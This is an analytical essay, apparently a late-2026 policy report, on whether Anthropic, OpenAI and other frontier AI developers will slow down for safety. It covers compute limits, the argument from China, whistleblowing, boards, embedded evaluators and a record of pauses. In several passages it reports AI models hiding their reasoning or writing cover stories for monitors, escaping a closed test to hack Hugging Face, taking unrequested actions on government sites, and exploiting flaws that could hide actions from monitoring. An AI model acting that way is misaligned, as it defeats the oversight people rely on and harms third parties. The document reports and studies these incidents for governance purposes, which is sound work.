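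Kaplan also thinks labs could cheat with almost no downside by changing how they train a model so that its loss looks worse while it stays just as capable. A limit on pre-training alone would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. 凤凰网科技 reports that Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, picks out another weakness in Kaplan's reply: labs held at a limit could spend the time finding better ways to train.

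The two companies' positions overlap. Pachocki's proposal already allowed for measurements other than loss, and Kaplan would keep loss as one of several. Kaplan would also measure a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. The last of these comes closest to the danger both men want to avoid, AI improving itself without human oversight. But it is harder to measure than loss, and a company could dispute the result.

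OpenAI measured its loss on its own private code, so rivals can't compare their models with OpenAI's on the same test. A common limit would need a shared set of text that no company had trained on, and someone trusted to run the test. The proposal also depends on measuring how well people understand and monitor a model, and there is no agreed scale for that. Without one, each company would decide for itself when it understood and monitored its model well enough to cross the next limit.

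Publishing loss figures could make every company hurry in the one-round race that Armstrong and colleagues describe. Publishing them is more likely to help if the companies have already said how they will respond when a rival crosses a limit.

### The argument from China

Amodei rejects a complete stop partly because no American law would bind Chinese developers. He wants the United States to pursue safety agreements with China while continuing to restrict exports to it, and he welcomed the White House's steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

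A lead gives American companies some room to slow down without any agreement. Suppose they are $L$ months ahead and slow to a fraction $f$ of their former speed, while Chinese developers carry on as before. The Chinese developers catch up after

$$\frac{L}{1-f}$$

months. With a nine-month lead, American companies could go at half speed for 18 months or at three-quarters speed for three years. Either way, they would reach the point where the lead runs out nine months later than they otherwise would have. The lead therefore limits how much extra time they can gain, however they spread it out. Export controls could give them more time by making the lead longer. The formula also assumes that Chinese developers learn nothing from American ones. If they partly follow American research, a slowdown in the United States would slow them too.

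This makes the argument about China much stronger against a long halt than against a moderate slowdown. That argument also gives American companies little reason to race one another. A rule that slowed them all equally would reduce their shared lead over China, but none would lose ground to another American company.

A longer slowdown would need China's cooperation. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the two countries. If they do, China would have to believe that an AI disaster would ruin it as well, and to see quickly enough whether the United States was keeping to the agreement, but it would not have to trust American intentions or share American values. Verification would be harder than between American companies, because neither government is likely to welcome the other's inspectors into its best laboratories. Each side could learn about some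 accidents through an incident hotline, but not about a secret training run.

Export controls complicate a deal between the United States and China to slow down. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, the leader slows down until the follower catches up, and then both advance only as fast as safety work allows. Amodei wants the two countries to cooperate while the United States keeps its lead. China would have less reason to accept this, since it would have to slow down while still behind.

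## Whether people inside AI companies can raise and act on bad news

A developer can slow down because of a danger only if it knows about it, and its staff usually find out first because they use new models before anyone else. Many of them are already worried. For example, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade above 10%. But a company can employ many people with such worries and still act as if the risk were small.

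### How warnings lose their force

Suppose a tester finds that a new model sometimes writes a false account of its reasoning. She thinks the company should not train a successor until someone can explain why.

An employee who raises bad news may have few allies, because people who think a company is reckless tend to turn down its job offers or leave. Seven OpenAI employees left and founded Anthropic in 2021, mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough, according to former employees interviewed by Nolan (2026) in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*. Growth can also reduce the share of worried employees, even if nobody leaves. For example, if 60% of a company's 500 employees are seriously worried about losing control of AI, but only 20% of its next 4,500 recruits are, the worried share falls to 24%. Anthropic now has more than 5,000 employees, and people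 who know the company told Nolan that it has at times struggled to keep its safety culture as it grew. There is good evidence that some worried people leave, but we can only guess how many others never apply and how much this changes a company's decisions.

Anthropic tries to hire people who would put safety ahead of money. One applicant recalled an interviewer asking how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock went to zero (Mills 2026, *Anthropic candidates face blunt money question in job interviews*). This is a weak filter, because candidates can guess the answer Anthropic wants, and some pay thousands of dollars for interview coaching. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, has questioned whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons.

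The tester's pay gives her another reason to keep quiet. *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity* points out that AI companies pay nearly all their staff, including the people who decide whether a model is safe to release, largely in shares. Those shares would probably lose value if the company stopped releasing models. If the tester owns $3 million in shares and her warning causes a delay that cuts the price by 10%, she loses $300,000. The post proposes paying risk evaluators in cash. A company could easily do this for a small team, but the evaluators would still depend on the company for their jobs, and many would already own shares.

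Owning shares also gives the tester a reason to prevent an accident that would ruin the company. Shares distort her judgement most when the company would profit from a risk that falls mainly on outsiders. The conflict of interest is clear, but nobody seems to have measured how much it changes testers' conclusions.

A researcher who raises bad news will still need computing power to repeat her experiment, access to the newest model and permission to publish. The company controls all of these, so it can stop her work without forbidding it. When Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, resigned in May 2024, he said the team had struggled to get computing power, which OpenAI had publicly pledged to provide.

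A researcher's finding about a possible danger can lose force as it moves through the company. The evaluation team might judge that it falls below the threshold for action. The risk report might then rate the overall risk as low, and executives might approve the next model because of the report. Everyone would have done their job without anyone deciding that the danger was worth accepting.

The public version of a recent Anthropic report expressed less doubt than the private version. In August 2026 the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the most likely figure just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. The nonprofit evaluator METR read both versions and calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's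 main indicators.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models in mid-July was low, but thinks those models may already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Anthropic's executives could read the private version, so this case doesn't show that bad news failed to reach them. It remains mostly conjecture that warnings get weaker as they are passed up to executives.

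### What employees told Axios

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on interviews with more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They told Axios that many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their most powerful internal models. In tests, these models had been difficult or even impossible to contain. The most advanced sometimes hid their reasoning entirely or wrote a "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Researchers feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety, and several employees said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

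Some sources thought that researchers could fix the problems, while others doubted it and wanted the companies to stop training new models. People inside and outside the companies were also debating whether to keep the strongest models for internal use. A company could then sell scientific or business products built on a model without giving customers the model itself.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests, and pointed to a delay in pre-training a recent model. Neither spokesperson addressed the complaint that executives are out of touch.

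Anthropic is right about internal models. Pachocki and Amodei worry about AI systems that speed up AI research, and companies can use such systems without releasing them. Customers and independent researchers can't find faults in a model that is kept internal, so employees' warnings would matter even more.

The Axios account is weak evidence of how common these fears are. Two dozen people would be about half a percent of Anthropic's staff alone, and not all of the sources work at either company. Worried employees also have more reason to talk to a reporter than contented ones. The sources are anonymous, so readers can't tell how many saw the tests and how many heard about them from colleagues.

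On-the-record statements support some of what they said. Pachocki has written that OpenAI can rely less and less on reading its models' reasoning, and Hubinger wrote in September that development was quickly becoming too fast for Anthropic to keep safe. The fear that executives will choose profit is harder to check because it is a prediction. An outside body could at least survey all employees anonymously every few months to find out how many share that fear.

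### Resignations

Leike said in May 2024 that safety at OpenAI had come second to new products, and he had seen the effects on his own team. OpenAI lost him to a rival, Anthropic, later that month, which broadly fits Amodei's idea of a race to the top.

Jacob Coxon, a pre-training researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and left the industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic and accused both of "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026).

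*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026) reports that the whistleblower resigned after four months at Anthropic, two months before he would have received any of his shares. He still owns shares in OpenAI, but the general slowdown he wants would probably reduce their value, so it is hard to explain his warning by greed.

Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. But he feared that the pressure to race would eventually make companies cut corners in overseeing their models. He also thought that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped people justify pushing ahead. His resignation is good evidence of how one well-informed person judged the industry's direction, though that judgment could be wrong. It is weaker evidence about what Anthropic had done.

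Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with Coxon. One of them, Hubinger, wrote that the company was doing what it could but did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and then published his plan for pacing. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) concludes that Coxon and Amodei never disagreed about the facts. *OpenAI's 'Alien Mind' Essay, & Asimov's Three Laws* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Coxon, Amodei and Pachocki had signed the same statement asking governments to help create a brake for self-improving AI.

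At least some people at Anthropic can say alarming things in public, and the chief executive will take them seriously. But these people have much less power to change the decision to keep building frontier AI. Leaders who fully accept a warning may still believe that stopping alone would let a less careful developer take the lead. Better channels for bad news would not change their minds, but an enforceable agreement with rivals might.

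An employee can also warn people by resigning, but only once. Two months later, Coxon was outside Anthropic's headquarters with more than 100 protesters, calling for a ban on recursive self-improvement. He could speak freely, but he could no longer see the company's newest models or argue with the people training them.

### Protection for whistleblowers

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign exit papers promising never to disparage the company, and threatened to take back shares they had already earned if they refused. OpenAI dropped these terms after the news site Vox revealed them, and said it had never taken back anyone's shares.

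Employees who complain internally may fear for their jobs. OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 after he sent its board a memo about weak security. He says the memo contributed to his dismissal, but OpenAI denies that it did. Outsiders can't tell who is right without the company's internal records.

Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report lawbreaking, but a company can take a very large risk with AI without breaking any law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, partly fills this gap by forbidding frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and keep anyone who uses it informed.

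The Act covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents, so it might not have covered a pre-training researcher like Coxon. It protects reports to the authorities or to certain people within the company, but not posts on social media. A general fear about where the race is heading would probably not count as a specific danger. The law is most useful to someone who has a specific result about a model, like the tester in the example.

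### Boards that may put safety before profit

Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both public benefit corporations, which are companies legally set up to pursue a stated public benefit as well as profit. Delaware law requires their directors to balance that benefit with shareholders' financial interests and the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects. A board can therefore give up revenue for safety with less fear that shareholders will sue. But the law doesn't say how much weight safety should get, and members of the public can't sue if the board gives it too little.

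Anthropic's Nasdaq listing on 19 November 2026 changed who can enforce its duty to balance profit against other interests, such as safety. In an unlisted Delaware company, shareholders need to own 2% of the shares to sue over this balance, which would be $20 billion worth at a valuation of $1 trillion. In a listed company, $2 million worth is enough. A small group of safety-minded shareholders could now bring a case, but so could investors who think Anthropic gives up too much profit for safety.

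Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. When Anthropic announced the Trust in 2023, it gave the trustees the power to elect some of the directors at first and a majority within about four years. The trustees receive notice of certain major decisions, but they don't manage the company or approve individual models, so they can influence a release only through the directors they choose.

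The Trust has used its main power, which is to choose directors. It chose Jay Kreps, a software executive, in 2024 and Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, in 2025. No public dispute appears to have shown whether the directors it chose would overrule Amodei on safety. The Trust's independence is also limited, because a large enough supermajority of shareholders can change its powers without the trustees' consent.

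The listing brought in public investors who may care less about Anthropic's mission than its early backers did. It also gave employees a market price to watch. Anthropic was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, but its value fell towards $1 trillion within ten days. After swings like that, directors may find it harder to announce a long delay. Shortly before the listing, Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) called the company's safety culture relatively strong but still inadequate.

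OpenAI's nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, has more direct power. Since a restructuring in October 2025, it has been able to appoint and remove the operating company's directors. Its Safety and Security Committee can also stop the release of a model, even one that meets the company's risk thresholds. However, nearly all the directors sat on both boards at the time of the restructuring, so the Foundation's directors were largely overseeing themselves.

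In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board used its strongest power and dismissed the CEO, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Most of the directors who had removed him then left the board. Money may have been one reason for the revolt, since many employees were about to sell shares in a deal that his removal put at risk. Loyalty and the board's failure to explain its decision could also explain it.

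OpenAI's staff brought back a chief executive the board had fired, which shows that a board's legal power has little effect if employees won't accept its decision. Employees have much more power when they act together, because a company can replace one researcher who refuses to train a model, but not 700. Employees who agreed on a safety demand could use the same power.

### Evaluators with a desk inside the company

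Embedded evaluators can find bad news without owning shares in the company or depending on it for a promotion. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that a team from METR had started to receive employee-like access, and said that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess.

A team of six independent researchers has company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Сизов (2026) in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to the researchers as they would to colleagues. A worried tester could therefore show them her results without resigning or calling a reporter.

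Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove certain categories of information, such as customer data, legal advice and details of model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

METR's first large assessment under high access showed how much this right to redact matters. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, though they would not have been surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

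METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from this assessment, a broader right than the one it described in October. It said the redactions were meant to keep rivals from learning how to speed up. That is a reasonable aim, since publishing such details could make the race faster. But readers can't check most of METR's reasoning, so they have to trust its judgement.

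OpenAI announced its own arrangement in November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire each work within an agreed scope and publish their own findings. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Even a short delay could matter if it meant that a warning came out after a model's release instead of before.

Both arrangements differ in important ways from the bank supervision to which Anthropic compares its own:

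| | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI | Resident bank examiners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of access | Company's permission | Company's permission, within an agreed scope | Law |
| Publication | Yes, with redactions | Yes, with redactions and possible delays | Findings mostly confidential |
| Power to order changes | None announced | None announced | Yes, backed by fines |

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and is too close to Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges points out that an accountant with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit. METR has not claimed to be an auditor, and an earlier post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, says that METR never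 meant to suggest it was providing meaningful oversight.

METR has less of a financial conflict of interest than some other evaluators. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* explains that it accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although companies give it access and free use of their models. Anthropic pays another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, but admits that pooled or government funding would be better, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). Accenture also makes money by helping businesses use AI, so it has an interest in the industry's growth. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

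The American agency that examines national banks gets its money from fees the banks pay, but a bank can't withhold its fee or dismiss the examiners because it dislikes a finding. Under a similar law, AI companies could pay for their evaluators without being able to choose or dismiss them.

Legal authority alone would not be enough. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. The supervisors had found many of the bank's weaknesses and had the power to act, but they did not force it to fix them in time. METR, by contrast, can tell the public that something is wrong but can't make Anthropic act.

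## What developers have done when safety conflicted with speed

As long as nobody can force a frontier developer to act on a warning, its record is the best guide to whether it will. A fair way to judge that record is to ask the same questions about every case: what the company had promised or what had gone wrong, what it would have given up by acting, what it did, and whether outsiders could check. Outside checks matter because the company's own account is often the only evidence that it gave anything up.

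### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, which aimed to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. The company pledged the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Other teams at OpenAI wanted computing power too, so keeping the pledge seemed likely to leave them with less.

OpenAI's 2023 pledge of a fifth of its computing power to its Superalignment team was smaller than it looked, because it was a fixed amount that didn't grow as OpenAI bought more. If a company's computing power triples every year, a fifth of what it had in 2023 is about 0.7% of what it has three years later. OpenAI also didn't say how much the team would get each year.

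The team apparently never got the computing power OpenAI had promised it. Leike and his co-lead, Ilya Sutskever, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for computing power and had never given it anything close to 20%. This agrees with what Leike said publicly when he resigned. OpenAI could reply that other teams took over the work and that the four years don't end until July 2027. But OpenAI doesn't publish how much computing power it uses for alignment, so outsiders can't tell whether it is keeping the promise in some other form.

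### The promise to stop competing

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project was "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" and came close to building artificial general intelligence first. The Charter's example of a trigger was a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. If OpenAI kept this promise, it could lose its products, its lead and most of its value to investors.

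OpenAI has never announced that a rival met the condition, and it may never have to. OpenAI itself decides whether a rival is careful, shares its values and is close to succeeding, and the rival must also be ahead of OpenAI. In early September 2026, OpenAI's leaders were talking about the arrival of artificial general intelligence in connection with their own new model, according to *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026), so they probably did not think a rival was about to get there first. If two companies are level, both could have a clause like this without either ever having to act on it.

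Distrust makes OpenAI even less likely to use the clause. Herbst argues in *The Clause That Can’t Fire* (2026) that the labs race because they fear one another, and that each chief executive thinks he is "the safe pair of hands". A developer that trusts none of its rivals never has to keep a promise to give way to a trustworthy one. The promise would have meant more if the Charter had let someone outside OpenAI decide when the condition was met.

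### Safety frameworks that depend on rivals

Later promises were more specific. Most frontier developers now publish a safety framework, which lists the dangerous capabilities they test for and the safeguards they must have in place before they continue developing or deploying a model. OpenAI calls its version the Preparedness Framework.

When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it added that it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

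The argument for this provision is sensible. If anyone can already download a model that helps people make a weapon, keeping a similar model off the market protects the public much less. But every company can use the same argument, so the least careful developer can lower the standard for all the others, even if each of them stays slightly more careful than that developer. The public would know that OpenAI had used the provision only if OpenAI kept its promise to say so, and only OpenAI would judge whether the overall risk had gone up.

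Anthropic went further in February 2026. Under the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, it had committed to pause training more capable models whenever it could not meet the safety requirements for them, regardless of what other developers were doing. To keep this commitment, Anthropic might have had to stop for an unknown length of time while its rivals continued.

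The 2026 revision removed that commitment. Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It promises to publish safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models, and to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts. It would delay development if its leaders believed both that Anthropic was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

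Anthropic's Jared Kaplan told *Time* magazine that stopping would not have helped anyone while competitors were moving ahead. The company also argued that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The science of testing had also proved less clear than Anthropic had hoped in 2023, so it was often hard to say whether a model had crossed a threshold.

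These are serious reasons, but Anthropic already knew in 2023 that it had competitors. A promise to pause unilaterally is useful mainly when rivals are not pausing, yet that is why Anthropic withdrew it. This case is the best evidence here for the view that companies in a race will give up safety commitments as those commitments become a disadvantage. Anthropic did withdraw the promise openly, which is better than keeping it on paper and ignoring it when it applied.

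### From the Hugging Face attack to the release of Astra

On 4 June 2026, Anthropic warned that recursive self-improvement could arrive within two years and called on the major labs to slow down or temporarily pause. It had reportedly filed confidential papers for its share sale a few days earlier, according to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). Anthropic gave up little by making the call, since it was asking all the major labs to slow down together.

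In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more advanced, unreleased model. The models escaped the closed test, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which they had identified as a possible source of models and data for completing the test. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) points out that this was the only hack disclosed that summer in which a model escaped a closed test. In the others, at Anthropic and Meta, the developer had given the model internet access, either on purpose or by mistake.

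On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had "critical" hacking abilities, and it slowed work on the model, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*. Critical is the highest level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which requires safeguards for such a model during development, not just before release. This written rule probably affected OpenAI's decision to slow down.

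On 18 August, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it was slowing down because of the Hugging Face attack and the early evidence about Astra. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*, it had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, though smaller runs and tests continued. Darth Sahara (2026) reported in *OpenAI замедлила обучение своих сильнейших моделей на две недели* that OpenAI also added 20% in computing costs for monitoring. The company will have to keep paying that cost for as long as the extra monitoring runs, which may be longer than the pause.

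Outsiders couldn't easily tell how much of a pause this was. OpenAI wrote that it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling", so the two-week slowdown may already have ended when OpenAI announced it. Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that the company did not answer a question about when the slowdown had begun. Altman wrote that the whole field would have to agree on safety standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime".

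OpenAI released Astra as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after saying it could not rule out critical hacking abilities. Five days later it announced that an unreleased model more powerful than Astra had solved one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The slowdown may have delayed both models, but neither delay can have been very long.

### The September endorsements and OpenAI's second pause

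The calls for slower development came within a week of each other. Pachocki published his on 6 September, the same day OpenAI reported how much work its AI agents were doing for its researchers. Constantin (2026) noted the coincidence in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*. Amodei followed on 12 September, and Altman and Musk supported him. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, called this a rare moment of agreement among competing labs.

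None of these statements committed a company to a date or a limit, but they did carry some legal and political risk, including the subscribers' antitrust lawsuit. The Trump administration also opposed a pause. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September that the United States couldn't pause because China wouldn't.

Within two weeks, OpenAI again had to choose between safety and speed. On 25 September it disclosed that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which its agents had taken actions nobody had requested while searching US government websites. For instance, some agents posted freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere on the internet. A few hours later, OpenAI said it had paused training of its latest models. It would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to have to pause again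 in future (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, six days after the announcement, but the public learned this only on 23 October. OpenAI then explained more specifically that it had paused because a research model had used a configuration error to get limited internet access in September. During the pause, the company cut off internet access and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it fixed. These details come from Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

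OpenAI found a problem, stopped, tested its defences and repaired them, as a responsible developer should. But it needed only its own confidence to resume, not the agreement of any outside body. The day before OpenAI's announcement, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI, published findings from a separate review conducted earlier in the year. They had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had repaired all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but Reuters reports that METR and Redwood had not verified this.

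The pause also protected OpenAI from more immediate trouble. By October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Another serious break-in could have led to lawsuits, driven away customers and angered the government, so even a company that cared only about profit might have paused for six days.

Anthropic responded to its own incidents by restricting tests instead of training. On 9 October, after finding more cases, which it considered less severe, it cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its security and monitoring reliably caught such behaviour. Herbst presents this as a sign of how frightened the labs have become. It is also a fairly small sacrifice, although tests without the internet may be less informative about how a model will behave when it has access.

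### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic's biggest step came in November, when it postponed pre-training its next model from that month to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It had decided that it could not yet align or secure its next generation of models well enough. Amodei announced the delay on 30 November and said the company mainly wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained network) from theft and to improve its alignment.

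*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no incident had prompted Anthropic's delay and that the company would extend it if necessary. Anthropic therefore had less need than OpenAI to calm customers or regulators, which makes the delay better evidence of its priorities than OpenAI's pauses are of OpenAI's. Anthropic also announced the delay 11 days after its shares began trading, too late to help sell them in the initial offering.

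Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is almost half of a three-month lead. The financial cost is harder to estimate, but a rough calculation gives a ceiling. Suppose the next model would raise Anthropic's quarterly revenue by $8 billion, which is what another quarter of 47% growth would add. A six-week delay would then lose the company about $3.7 billion in revenue. Anthropic can afford that loss, which is large but equals only 2.5% of the cash, investments and credit it had at the end of September.

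Nobody outside Anthropic can yet confirm how much it gave up by pausing pretraining. StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes the announcement. One reader commented that Anthropic might simply have finished pretraining one set of models and moved its computers to post-training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. A third pointed to other sacrifices, such as moving a significant number of researchers from improving capabilities to alignment and safety.

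The suspicion is reasonable, but METR's team at Anthropic could quite easily check whether the company had delayed a run that was otherwise ready to start. The team would need to see the training schedule from before the decision and how Anthropic used its computers afterwards.

Anthropic has also held back general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. This affects sales more directly, but it does much less to address risks from models used inside the company. For those, Anthropic has its 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve later ones.

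Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a large part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees only partly. He thinks the company sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company in the near term and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times circumstances leave it little choice in ways outsiders can't easily see.

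### What the delay achieves

In the AI Futures Project's modelling, the six-week delay in pre-training puts off the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, according to Lifland. The group thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

A six-week delay could set Anthropic back by only a few days, mainly because it postponed one training run and continued its research. Its staff and AI agents can spend those weeks running experiments, improving existing models and finding better training methods, and the run can then use whatever they have learned. In a race where research speeds up further research, the start date of a single run makes little difference if the research continues.

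The 14-day wait attracted less attention, but the model gives it a larger effect if Anthropic keeps it up throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research. The group also modelled the wait of 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require:

| Measure | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---:|---:|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
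| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

In both cases, the first milestone is delayed by roughly the length of the wait, and the second by up to twice as much. This makes sense because a company that always has to wait two weeks, unlike one that is delayed only once, is always doing its research with slightly older and weaker AI.

All these figures are medians from wide ranges of outcomes, and they depend on the group's assumptions about how much AI speeds up research. The estimate for the longer wait is also generous, because it assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to protect its weights from theft, the delay could be valuable even if dangerous capabilities arrive on almost the same date. But the estimated two to three days is very little extra time for alignment research.

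### The White House deadlines and the AI Safety Index

On 3 December 2026, the White House said that the six signatories of its Accord on Super Intelligence (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

Anyone will be able to check whether a company has named an auditor by the end of the year, whereas no one could check whether OpenAI kept its pledge of computing power. But the companies will be choosing auditors before there are standards to audit them against. The deadlines will also be much easier for some companies to meet than for others. Anthropic and OpenAI already have outside evaluators, so they may have to change little.

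The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that organised the best-known call for a pause in 2023, compares companies more systematically in its *AI Safety Index*. For the edition of December 2025, its staff collected evidence on 35 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing. They used public documents and companies' answers to a survey. A panel of eight independent experts then graded each company in each area, and the institute averaged the grades:

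| Company | Overall grade |
|---|:---:|
| Anthropic | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C |
| xAI | D |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D |
| Meta | D |
| DeepSeek | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− |

As in that summer's edition, no company got better than a D for its plans to control much more capable AI. The index is useful for comparing companies, and the gap between the top three and the rest is large enough to be meaningful. But it relies heavily on what companies publish, so a company can improve its grade by writing a better document. The grades also go out of date quickly. Less than three months after coming top, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, and the grades predate all of the pauses in 2026.

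### Telling costly action from cheap action

To judge how much a company gave up by taking an action, we need to know what it would have done otherwise, which is why Anthropic's training schedule matters. A company may give up almost nothing by pausing if it needs the pause for its own security or if the pause falls between two training runs.

| Action | What the company gave up | What outsiders could check |
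|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's computing pledge, 2023 | Apparently much less than it had promised | No figures |
| Stop-and-assist clause | Nothing so far | Only whether OpenAI announces that it applies |
| Anthropic's commitment to pause | Nothing known before it withdrew the commitment | The old and new wording |
| OpenAI's August slowdown | Two weeks of some training, a large run on hold, and 20% in computing costs for monitoring | Announcement, but no start date |
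| OpenAI's September pause | About six days of training | Dates, which it gave partly in retrospect |
| Anthropic's training delay | At least six weeks on one run | Announcement only |
| Anthropic's hold on releases | Sales of new models | Whether new models go on general sale |

On this evidence, developers will accept delays of days or weeks. Nobody has yet shown that one would accept a delay long enough to make it fall behind its competitors. The two promises that could have required such a sacrifice were OpenAI's promise to help a rival, which has never applied, and Anthropic's promise to pause, which the company withdrew.

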